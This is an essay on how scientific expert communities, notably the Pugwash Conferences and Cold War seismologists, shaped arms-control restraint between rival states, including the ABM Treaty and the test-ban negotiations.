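# Scientific communities and restraint between rival powers, from Pugwash to AI researchers in the United States and China

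## What an expert community is and how it might restrain rival states

Scientists in rival states have several times agreed that their governments should hold back a weapon or a line of research, and then tried to persuade them to do so. The best-known attempt is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings that have brought together scientists from opposing sides since 1957, mainly to discuss nuclear weapons. Seismologists worked on detecting nuclear tests, and biologists on banning germ weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers in the United States and China now face much the same question. These scientists seek restraint, which means deliberately not doing, publishing or building something that is technically possible.

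Restraint between rivals is hard to explain, because each government suspects that the other will use any pause to get ahead. Yet the scientists on the two sides often read the same papers, trust the same kinds of experiment and may fear the same outcome. Some scholars trace arms control, meaning limits on weapons between states that remain rivals, partly to this common ground. Scholars disagree about how much the experts contributed, and much of the disagreement is about a concept from political science, the epistemic community ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge).

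### Haas's definition

The usual definition comes from a political scientist, Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the essay that opened a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, in his account, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to the knowledge that policy in that domain requires. The members may come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common:

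1. Normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act.
2. Causal beliefs, which they derive from analysing the practices that lead or contribute to a central set of problems in their domain, and which they use to work out how possible policies connect to desired outcomes.
3. Notions of validity, that is, criteria the members themselves define for weighing and validating knowledge in their domain.
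4. A common policy enterprise: a set of practices tied to the problems on which they bring their competence to bear, presumably because they are convinced that human welfare will gain.

Haas counts cetologists, the biologists who study whales, as an epistemic community in the dispute over whaling, one of the cases in the special issue. A group of them would qualify if its members wanted whale stocks to last, believed that catches above a certain rate shrink a stock, settled their arguments with counts and population models, and pressed for catch limits on that basis. The environmentalists in the dispute also shared strong values, but Haas classes them as a lobbying coalition. He argues that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if findings undermined their causal beliefs, and that an interest group would not.

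A discipline fails the test for a different reason. Economists share training and a body of knowledge, but not a set of values about what policy should achieve. A subgroup that does share such values, such as the Keynesians, may qualify. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, draws nearly the same boundary. She excludes a gathering of Free Tibet activists, because moral conviction moves them rather than professional expertise, and the political scientists at a big annual conference, because they agree on little about policy. In her view, an entire discipline will rarely qualify. So the physicists of two rival states, or their AI researchers, do not form an epistemic community merely because they publish in the same journals. Calling a particular group of them an epistemic community requires evidence that its members want the same policy for the same reasons.

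### One community or two

A group that meets all four criteria may still work within a single country. Haas allows for national epistemic communities that work mainly on one government, and he expects some of them to become transnational as ideas spread through conferences, journals, joint research and informal contact. The distinction matters between rivals. In a transnational community, people in both states help form the common view. With parallel national communities, experts on one side develop an idea for their own reasons, and experts on the other side read it, adapt it and argue for it at home in terms of their own country's interest. The two groups can then recommend the same treaty without having any obligation to each other. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992), for example, traces nuclear arms control to an American community, itself a collection of factions, whose ideas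 later spread to the Soviet Union.

Haas expects a transnational community to have the more sustained and intense influence. He suggests that one can be recognised when people in different countries work together for a common policy although they share no material interest. Parallel communities may have their own advantage in a rivalry, since it is harder to accuse a scientist of foreign loyalties for reading a published paper than for working with foreign colleagues.

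Scholars disagree about how often members need to meet. Haas thinks they can do without regular formal meetings, while Cross puts far more weight on contact. She hypothesizes that cohesive communities persuade best, and that cohesion comes from rigorous selection and training, common professional norms, a common culture and frequent meetings, especially informal ones in small groups. She reports that military officials of the European Union often stay away from a meeting when their governments have given them firm instructions that go against an existing consensus, and send a deputy to read the instructions out. But these officers serve friendly states, and a Soviet physicist who did the same would have faced a different kind of risk.

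During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to about 1990, most industrial countries belonged to either an American-led Western bloc or a Soviet-led Eastern one, and scientists had few ways to talk across the divide. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes the first Pugwash conference as opening a rare channel between them. The meetings later became a forum for what diplomats call Track II talks, in which people who do not officially represent their governments discuss policy. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts. Both formats let experts from rival states meet but give them no authority to bind a government.

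### Four steps from shared belief to restraint

For scientists to bring about restraint between their states, they must agree on a norm and reach the people who make the decisions. Each side must also have reliable knowledge of what the other is doing and be able to keep its own commitment. The effort can fail at any of these four points.

Two rival states, North and South, could each build a missile that destroys satellites. Space scientists in both states have calculated that a few dozen hits would fill the most useful orbits with debris and leave neither with working satellites. Everyone who has checked the calculation accepts it.

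That is a shared fear but not yet a norm. The northern scientists want no interceptors. Their southern colleagues think tests at low altitude are acceptable, because the fragments soon fall back to Earth. The two groups agree on the physics but have no shared rule to propose. Experts can also agree completely and still give governments no reason to cooperate. In a real case that Haas mentions, talks on international commodity arrangements collapsed because the new consensus was that cooperation would bring no joint gains.

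Suppose the scientists do settle on a full ban. In North they brief the president, but in South the academy of sciences reports to a minister who doesn't pass the paper on, while the head of the missile forces sees the leader every week. The norm then has support in only one capital. Cross's summary of the research suggests that experts have more influence when they can reach all the top decision-makers, when they shape the early terms of a debate rather than the final decision, and when their aims fit the norms that institutions already hold. Ronald Krebs, a critic she quotes, argues that leaders may defer to experts on the consequences of pollution but seldom learn about the basic issues of international politics from them. A weapons ban raises both technical questions and basic political ones, and a leader may take experts' advice only on the technical ones. The form of the state also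 matters, as Matthew Evangelista's work on Soviet scientists and arms control shows.

Suppose both leaders now accept the ban. A good radar can detect a test, but an interceptor stored in a shed looks much like any other rocket. Northern intelligence reports new building at a southern plant. The northern president would prefer the ban but orders fifty interceptors just in case. The two states lack verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Expert communities do not automatically supply it. The information Haas has in mind describes physical and social processes and the likely consequences of actions, and he explicitly distinguishes it from guesses about other states' intentions. Northern scientists may know well what their southern friends believe, but they learn little from that about what a southern factory makes. Experts can help with verification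 when their field's own instruments can detect the forbidden act.

Finally, even if northern inspectors worked in every southern plant and found nothing, the ban would still depend on South keeping its promise in the future. A new leader in South or the threat of war could make interceptors seem worth more than clean orbits. The inspectors could report a breach but not prevent it, and the scientists who gave their word never controlled the factories. Commitments last longer when leaving them is slow or damaging, for example because a state has dismantled the production line or would lose something it values under the same treaty. Scientists can propose such arrangements, but only governments can put them in place.

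### Objections and the problem of proof

States also hold back for reasons unrelated to scientists, for example because a weapon may cost too much or work badly. It is therefore easy to credit experts with restraint that would have happened anyway, and the literature contains several other reasons to be cautious about giving them credit.

Sceptics suspect that governments use experts more than they listen to them. Haas concedes much of this, since leaders sometimes seek advice to justify a policy they already want and can share the blame with their advisers if it fails. But he adds that experts consulted for political reasons may still move policy toward goals those leaders did not have in mind. Krebs goes further and asks whether members of expert communities simply reflect their own country's culture and strategic interests. Rivalry gives more reason for suspicion, because a government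 can send scientists abroad to promote its position. Kraft and colleagues note that some critical histories have presented scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Historians have documented Eastern bloc attempts to influence Western debates about peace, though Kraft and colleagues consider the effect of these attempts on policy far from clear.

Evidence of experts giving advice that goes against their sponsors would answer this objection. Haas gives an example from the protection of the ozone layer, where atmospheric scientists employed by a company stuck to their scientific beliefs against its immediate economic needs. The equivalent between rival states would be a scientist who argues at home, at some personal sacrifice, for a position that the other side's scientists share and the ministry dislikes. Agreeable speeches at a joint conference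 are much weaker evidence, because a delegation under instructions would make them too.

It is also hard to tell whether experts influenced a policy, since a government may adopt what they recommended for other reasons. Risse-Kappen (1994) faced this problem in *Ideas do not float freely*, a study of how the Cold War ended. In 1982 an international commission under Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, published a report on "common security". The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made much the same case in February 1986, when he told a party congress that security between the Soviet Union and the United States could only be mutual. Risse-Kappen asks whether the link was causal or only a correlation, and looks for evidence connecting the two. The commission's Soviet member, Georgii Arbatov, belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of foreign policy advisers in the early years, and Gorbachev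 seems to have had no firm views on foreign policy before he took office. Gorbachev later called his own views "close or identical" to those of the Palme commission and other European Social Democrats. In December 1988 he announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet troops.

None of this is conclusive, and Risse-Kappen allows that Gorbachev's tributes to Western thinkers could have been self-serving. But a comparison between countries strengthens the argument. The same ideas affected Soviet policy in less than four years and West German policy in about ten, and never gained comparable weight in Washington. Risse-Kappen concludes that ideas from abroad need channels into the political system and domestic partners who can form a winning coalition. That seems right, but Risse-Kappen also grants that outside pressure had already created a demand for new ideas in Moscow, so the study explains the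 content of the new Soviet policy better than why policy changed. The network included party politicians as well as researchers, so it fits Haas's definition only loosely.

Haas calls his method for proving influence "straightforward but painstaking". The researcher identifies the community's members and their beliefs, traces whom they reached and when, works out which credible outcomes their influence ruled out, and tests rival explanations. The researcher also compares countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, and the period of its activity with the years before and after. Much of this is impossible for secret weapons. Kraft and colleagues point out that many of the relevant files remain classified, and that influence through an informal channel is difficult to assess in any case. They distinguish direct influence on state policy from indirect influence on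 the climate of opinion, and think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence. Part of their evidence is that heads of state sent messages of support to its conferences in the 1960s. These messages show that governments took notice, but they were easy to send. A dated memorandum in which an official changes position and gives the scientists' argument as the reason would be much stronger evidence.

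Experts also disagree with one another. Haas observes that when the evidence is ambiguous and specialists divide into factions, politics tends to settle the matter more than technical merit does, and each government can pick the experts it likes. Counting the experts on each side is of little help, since a large majority may agree on the danger but differ over the remedy. It is more useful to find out whether they divide by country. If scientists in both countries split in roughly the same proportions over the same technical point, the disagreement is probably scientific, and each camp may have a real ally abroad. If nearly all the experts in one state disagree with nearly all those in the other, national interest or pressure from above becomes the more likely explanation, and there are probably two communities rather than one.

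## Pugwash and nuclear arms control, 1957 to 1972

The founders of Pugwash believed that scientists on the two sides of the Cold War already belonged to one community. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist among its early leaders, called this community "vague but real", as Kraft and Sachse report in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020). Pugwash's best claim to have restrained the superpowers is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against nuclear missiles. Pugwash probably deserves some of the credit for the treaty, but there is much better evidence of what the scientists told each other than of how Soviet leaders acted on it.

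### The manifesto and the first meeting

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, made the crew ill and killed one of them. That December the British philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of nuclear war in a radio broadcast, which he then turned into a manifesto for eminent scientists to sign. He launched it in London on 9 July 1955. Ten others had signed it, including Albert Einstein, who did so shortly before he died.

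The Russell–Einstein manifesto called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and assess the danger. It argued that they should stop asking how their own side could win and instead ask "what steps can be taken to prevent a military contest" that would be disastrous for everyone. It didn't require them to be neutral between East and West, and admitted that most of its signatories were not.

Russell, a firm anti-communist, worked on the text with the communist French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Even so, the only signatory from the Eastern bloc was Leopold Infeld, a Pole. The historian Fabian Lüscher, in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), traces the one draft Russell sent to a Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. The Communist Party leadership approved Skobel'tsyn's reply, which was cautiously favourable but asked for a meeting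 to edit the final version. Russell published without holding the meeting, and no Soviet scientist signed. Russell and Joliot-Curie also wrote to the Chinese geologist Li Siguang. Foreign Ministry officials in Beijing spent months drafting replies in his name but never sent one.

The industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted the conference in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The 22 participants, 15 of them physicists, came from Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States. They set up a small Continuing Committee to organise further meetings and adopted three aims: to influence governments, to give scientists a channel of communication and to educate the public. It soon became hard to pursue all three at the same meetings.

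### Private talks and smaller groups

Scientists attended Pugwash meetings by invitation and as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation until 1973, put it. Perry Robinson (1998), a longtime participant, describes the working rules in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*. The organisers set national quotas to keep the meetings balanced, negotiated the agenda many months in advance, and closed most sessions to outsiders. Nobody could disclose who had said what without the speaker's permission. From 1958 the Continuing Committee also encouraged national groups. There were ten by 1962, and each worked in its own way.

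These rules protected participants from the political risks of speaking openly. A Soviet physicist who conceded a point in public would have been contradicting his government in front of foreigners, and an American who did so might be called a communist dupe at home. In a closed meeting, either could try out an argument and later drop it. The statement published at the end of each conference weakened that protection, because everyone present appeared to endorse every sentence.

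In September 1961, just after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, several participants in the Pugwash conference at Stowe, Vermont, declined to subscribe to its final statement. The Americans among them included Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, Robert Bowie, Amrom Katz and Donald Brennan, one of the early theorists of arms control. British participants with close ties to their government, such as Solly Zuckerman and William Penney, did not join them. Perry Robinson tentatively suggests that Stowe was a turning point, after which Pugwash retreated further from public declarations, which some participants found dangerously close to Cold War rhetoric. Kissinger later acknowledged the value of Pugwash's work, so he probably objected to the statement rather than the talks.

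American officials were impatient for a different format even before Stowe. State Department papers from 1960 and 1961, which the political scientist Bernd Kubbig used and Perry Robinson summarises, show that they thought an ideological faction was gaining ground at the expense of "serious discussions between technicians", in the words of Walt Rostow, who became an adviser to President Kennedy in 1961. At the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow, participants had proposed a separate US–Soviet study group on arms control and disarmament. The American side grew out of a committee that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences formed in March 1961, and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led it from 1962 until the project ended in 1975.

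In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) considers the conferences a valuable forum but concludes that the scientists could not have had much political effect without these smaller groups. This fits with Pugwash itself beginning to set up study groups in 1964, including one on biological warfare.

### The governments behind the delegates

The sessions were closed to the press, but governments still found ways to follow them. The party leadership in Moscow approved the Soviet delegation to the first meeting, three scientists and Vladimir Pavlichenko. Pavlichenko was officially a translator and aide, but according to Lüscher's chapter in Kraft and Sachse, he also monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet security service. He attended all the first fifteen conferences. Perry Robinson recalls that participants generally assumed Pavlichenko was a KGB officer, an assumption he must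 have known about but did nothing to correct.

The head of the delegation, Aleksandr Topchiev, was a chemist, a party member since 1932 and a former deputy minister. A month after the meeting, he sent a full report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He mentioned fierce political disagreements, especially with the Americans, but concluded that scientists from different systems could find "a common language" on the vital interests of mankind, a phrase the founders of Pugwash also used. Topchiev may well have believed this, but it was also safe to write, since the Soviet press was presenting Pugwash as an association whose views matched the party's.

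Western critics called the participants "stooges" and the organisation a "front". The charge led the Continuing Committee to break with Eaton, its main donor, whom much of the American public had come to see as pro-Soviet. Some Western scientists also had official ties. Kraft and colleagues cite the historian John Krige's claim that intelligence gathering played a part in the scientific exchanges around Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for civilian nuclear energy.

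Pavlichenko's presence is good evidence that Soviet delegates could not speak freely, especially in the early years. It is also evidence that somebody in Moscow was receiving reports of what the Americans said. That may have been an advantage, because Pugwash was meant to get arguments to a closed government.

In China the party's control was at least as tight. *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*, an article by the historian Gordon Barrett, uses newly available Chinese archives to examine the years 1957 to 1964. It describes how high-ranking party officials helped choose the scientists, shape their message and set their objectives. The officials wanted to win over sympathetic foreigners, show solidarity with the Soviet Union and, in 1960, possibly open a back channel. Officials briefed the physicist Zhou Peiyuan and other delegates before meetings and questioned them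 afterwards.

After the early conferences, China stayed away for a long time. Barrett (2022), in *'Friends and Comrades, We Fight against Imperialism'*, treats 1960 as the turning point and points to changes abroad and in domestic politics. Kraft and colleagues stress China's worsening relationship with the Soviet Union and its own nuclear weapons programme. Both are plausible reasons to leave. Once Beijing and Moscow were quarrelling, they had no solidarity to demonstrate, and China, which did not test its first bomb until October 1964, had little to gain from limits designed by two states that already had thousands. Chinese scientists therefore took no part in the discussions of missile defence that followed. They may have had views on the subject, but they could not present them at Pugwash without their government's consent.

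### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one site each.

Suppose that each side has 1,000 nuclear warheads and 100 interceptors, and that each interceptor can stop one warhead. A side that wants 1,000 warheads to get through must now build another 100, which is simpler and cheaper than building a defence that works. Its rival then adds interceptors, and the race continues. Interceptors also give each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. If one side fires all its warheads, the other's interceptors are nearly useless, because they stop 100 and 900 get through. But if the attacker first destroys 900 of its rival's warheads on the ground, only 100 remain for retaliation, and the attacker's interceptors can stop them all. The same defence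 therefore helps the side that strikes first far more than the side that waits.

American scientists worked out the argument against missile defences and put it to their Soviet colleagues in conversations in 1964. They said that such defences would fail against a determined opponent and would set off a race between offence and defence, and they proposed a treaty. *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection*, an article in *Physics Today*, credits two senior Soviet scientists with helping to persuade their government: Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences.

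Kubbig makes the stronger claim that Pugwash and the study group made a major contribution to two historic changes: the Soviet Union adopted an American approach to arms control that had been quite alien to it, and the Americans radically changed Moscow's position on missile defence. Testing claims like these requires following the argument from the American scientists to their Soviet colleagues, from them to the Soviet leadership, and from the leadership's beliefs to its decision. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* does this, mostly with evidence that Matthew Evangelista collected for his book *Unarmed Forces*.

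The scientists' change of mind is the best documented. Sources on the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation vary, but they suggest that he was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. An argument against incentives to strike first would have been unfamiliar, because Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Soviet scientists could have read the American debate in journals, and some critics of missile defence who never attended Pugwash did. But they would have found the case made there in terms of American interests, with nobody to answer their objections.

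Most of the evidence for the next step concerns scientists' opportunities to reach political leaders. Soviet participants had personal or institutional connections to the leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to the prime minister and to the commission that dealt with arms control. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and political leaders learned of the dispute. A delegation under tight instructions would be unlikely to disagree so openly. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. Evangelista thinks that a KGB man among the participants could have reported directly to the top leadership. But Rani finds only very limited evidence that any scientist appealed to the leaders in person. The American papers from 1960 and 1961 provide no evidence on this step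 because they concern the format of the talks and predate the Soviet change of mind.

The decision itself is the hardest part to explain, because Soviet leaders had several other reasons to sign:

- Brezhnev and the prime minister wanted an arms control success, and better relations with Washington.
- Soviet missile defence projects had run into trouble. If the leaders had concluded that no effective system was feasible, a ban cost them almost nothing.
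- American officials made the same strategic argument before and during the official negotiations, so the leaders would have heard it anyway.
- Soviet strategy was moving during the 1960s from striking first to deterring an attack, and much of the pressure for that change came from the military.

The Soviet government used the strategic argument both in public and in private messages to the Americans. This proves that somebody had explained it to the leadership, though a negotiator may use the other side's argument without believing it.

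Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. In one, the leaders' technical advisers had all lost faith in missile defence, and the leaders would have accepted limits whatever the scientists said about stability. In the other, which is Evangelista's view, some optimism about the technology remained and the scientists' warnings were crucial. She still calls the case a big win for Track II diplomacy. A reader commenting on the essay objects, fairly it seems, that this is hard to reconcile with giving the two accounts even odds.

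The two accounts may overlap, however. In 1964 the Americans argued both that missile defences would not work and that they were dangerous. Some of the pessimism in Moscow could therefore have come from the same conversations, although Soviet engineers also had their own failures to learn from. Pugwash probably made an agreement more likely at a time when Soviet leaders were already inclined towards one, but it may not have been decisive.

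Pugwash's role also ended before the later stages of restraint. Rani finds no sign that the governments used Pugwash to exchange information about their missile defence plans, and doubts that trust between scientists made officials trust each other. The scientists could not keep the United States from withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The treaty also did little to slow the growth of arsenals; the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept rising quickly after 1972.

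### One community or a channel between two

Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* uses the same treaty as its case and traces arms control to an American community of experts. He argues that leaders depended on theories and abstract models because there had been no nuclear war to learn from. American experts supplied these, and their government used them as its basis for negotiation.

Some of these experts were economists, such as Thomas Schelling, and others were scientists who had worked on defence. Jerome Wiesner had been staff director of the Gaither study, a 1950s review of American defences, and it convinced him that nothing could really protect the population in a global nuclear war. The group first had to win its argument at home. Adler notes that most senior American officers found the new theories odd.

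Kraft and Sachse report that Adler described Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people made and maintained connections. A switchboard joins callers who may have little in common. Kubbig, by contrast, considers both Pugwash and the study group epistemic communities in Haas's sense. Kraft and colleagues are closer to Adler's view and think Pugwash resembled an international non-governmental organisation more than an epistemic community.

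Adler's description fits the conferences better. Participants shared a fear of nuclear war, and many had scientific training, but they disagreed about policy. Some wanted complete disarmament, and others wanted to make deterrence safer. Opposition to nuclear deterrence was so strong in Japan that Pugwash's acceptance of deterrence caused tension within the organisation. At Stowe the participants could not agree on a closing statement.

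Kubbig has a better case for the small group that worked on missile defence. By 1967 at least a few Americans and Soviets appear to have believed that defences would feed an arms race, and to have wanted the same treaty. That comes close to a transnational community, although there is evidence of private beliefs for very few of the Soviet members. But the members did not develop the idea together. Rani finds that Pugwash passed on an existing American proposal, and has no evidence that the meetings produced a new one. So Pugwash seems to have begun as a channel between two national groups, and a small community seems to have formed around missile defence because the two groups kept meeting for long enough.

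### A statistical test

In *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*, Chen examines whether scientists' meetings usually go with cooperation between their states, which a single treaty cannot show. Chen uses data on about 5,000 Pugwash participants and on nuclear treaties between states, divides the years from 1957 to 2007 into five periods, and builds a two-layer network for each. One layer links states through treaties, and the other links scientists who attended the same Pugwash meetings. Each scientist is also linked to a home country.

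The analysis uses an exponential random graph model, which gives the observed network Y the probability Pr(Y, θ) = κ⁻¹ exp{θ′x(Y)}. The term x(Y) lists the counts of small patterns in the network, θ gives each pattern a weight, and the constant κ makes the probabilities add up to one. The pattern of most interest is a four-link loop in which states A and B have a treaty link, a scientist from A has met a scientist from B, and each scientist is linked to their home country. A positive weight means that such loops are more common than the rest of the model would predict. The model also accounts for region, trade, possession of nuclear weapons, similarity in the treaties that states sign, and the tendency of states with common partners to form links with each other.

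Chen finds evidence of this alignment in four of the five periods. In the third and fourth (1985 to 1990 and 1991 to 1999), states with open political systems account for it. Chen's explanation is that scientists in such states can reach officials more easily and give them information that helps them cooperate.

The alignment is useful evidence that the two kinds of contact go together beyond a few famous cases, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. Better relations between two governments could produce both a treaty and more travel permits for scientists, and in Chen's own theory influence runs in both directions. The second period runs from 1965 to 1984, so we cannot tell from it whether the scientists met before or after a treaty signed in 1972. Attendance at the same meeting is also a weak measure of contact, since two people at a conference of 200 may never have spoken.

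The result for open political systems is harder to reconcile with the ABM Treaty, where scientists are supposed to have persuaded the Soviet government, which was the closed one. The two findings concern different decades and may both be right. Few people in the Soviet Union of the 1960s could reach the leadership, but several Pugwash participants could.

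## Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

Pugwash scientists could explain to each other why missile defences were dangerous, but they couldn't find out what the other side was building. Seismologists, who study earthquakes, could record another country's underground nuclear tests from their own, without asking permission, because the explosions send waves through the Earth. From 1958, American and Soviet experts argued about whether such recordings were good enough to police a test ban.

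### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

Earthquakes and underground nuclear explosions both send out seismic waves. About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, roughly the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). A test ban is verifiable only for explosions large enough for seismologists to distinguish from earthquakes.

Earthquakes and explosions both produce body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior, and surface waves, which travel along its surface. In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake relied on the fastest body wave, a pulse of compression called the P-wave. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. But background noise often hides the first movement.

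In the 1960s, researchers found a better way to identify explosions, which produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes with equally strong body waves. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early test-ban talks, gives the example of an American test in the Aleutian Islands. The test's surface waves had a magnitude of 3.9, while those of a comparable earthquake would have reached about 6.1. Each unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been more than a hundred times larger. For tests in Nevada, the average difference was about sixfold.

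To estimate a bomb's yield, meaning its explosive energy, seismologists use a formula that they derive from past tests: m = a + b log Y. Here m is the body-wave magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a and b vary from one test site to another. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75. American experts were then using m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y. Subtracting 3.9 from 4.75 leaves 0.85, which makes log Y 1.275 and Y about 19 kilotons. Later formulas give very different yields for the same magnitude:

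| Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|
| American assumption, 1960: m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, published in 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

Seismic waves weaken more in the hot rock under Nevada than in the rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The American proposal would therefore have restricted Soviet tests much more than American ones, though neither government seems to have realised this.

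A state could also try to hide a test by exploding the bomb in a huge cavity, where the surrounding rock springs back instead of cracking. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated in 1959 that this might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300. A bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima could then have escaped detection. An American government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Digging the cavity was hard. By 1965 an American project had spent over $3.2 million on plans for a 100-ton test explosion without starting construction.

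### The experts in Geneva

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish whether a ban was enforceable before he negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, considered the ban a political decision and expected the scientists to work out the details. American and Soviet experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, along with experts from three other Western and three other Eastern bloc countries. They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada.

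The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events down to five kilotons. The conference recommended a system close to Penney's and declared that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible. But it didn't settle who would decide when to inspect unidentified events on site. The West wanted inspections to follow automatically, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

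The agreement lasted about four months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected, and that the Geneva system would work reliably only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. When the experts met again that November, they quarrelled about almost everything. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* follows the quarrel through the verbatim records. Soviet scientists said that the American seismograph distorted the signals, and they left out readings they considered unreliable. The Americans accused them of manipulating the statistics.

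The two delegations fitted different lines to the data. The American formula was M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviet one was M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y, where M is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton explosion therefore had a magnitude of 3.65 for the Americans and 4.2 for the Soviets. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year above their magnitude, while the Soviets expected 3,000 above theirs.

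The Soviet Union wanted a quick ban and the United States wanted strict controls, and Barth finds that a scientist's position "correlated fully with his nationality". Although this suggests that each group was serving its government, Barth finds no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that the Americans had instructions to stress the disagreements. Hans Bethe, a prominent American supporter of a test ban, presented the cavity theory alongside Latter, who opposed one. This gave opponents of a ban their best technical argument, which is good evidence that Bethe was not just choosing science to suit his politics.

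The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude of 3.92 for one kiloton, about halfway between the two sides' estimates, though the delegations also disagreed about which magnitude scale to use. Soviet optimism about monitoring proved more accurate. The US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero, which was clear by the early 1970s. But by then seismologists could compare body waves with surface waves, a method neither delegation had proposed in 1959, so the Soviet scientists were partly lucky.

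Distrust also led the Americans to ignore useful evidence. In 1960 Soviet scientists reported that 660 tons of conventional explosive in Kirgizia had produced waves as strong as those of a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. Latter refused to accept the claim without details that confirmed it. The claim was about right, and it was an early hint that one formula would not fit both countries.

### Sealed stations and the 1963 treaty

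In September 1962 three American and three Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London suggested unmanned seismic stations with sealed instruments, which people soon called "black boxes". The design offered some protection against both tampering and spying. Western experts had worried that the staff of a Soviet station could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires to make an upward movement look like a downward one, and Soviet officials feared that foreign inspectors would spy.

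The Soviet government took up the idea that autumn, named three possible sites and offered to let international staff help install the boxes. This connects a Pugwash meeting to a government's negotiating position more clearly than anything in the history of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The government may have acted so quickly because the Soviet participants already had approval.

But the Soviet Union wanted the boxes to replace inspections, and the West wanted both. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy replied that two or three of these stations were far too few and that their data would still leave some events in doubt. In private talks that ended in January 1963, American officials thought seven stations might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three.

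The gap over inspections also narrowed. The United States asked for about twenty a year on Soviet territory in 1960 but had come down to seven by 1963. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, and returned to two or three in December 1962. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* contains a joint message in which Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the difference between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve".

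By the Americans' own figures, the two sides were closer than this suggests. In 1960 American officials thought that inspecting 30 per cent of unidentified events would deter cheating. By August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 such events a year above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union, so the same rule would have required three to five inspections. But by then the United States had dropped the magnitude threshold, and under a complete ban it also had to worry about many smaller events.

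In July 1963 negotiators in Moscow made a last attempt at a complete test ban. The American delegation included one seismologist, Frank Press, but his hosts said all the Soviet seismologists were away or unavailable. The negotiators then settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty has no verification provisions, because each state could detect such tests with its own equipment.

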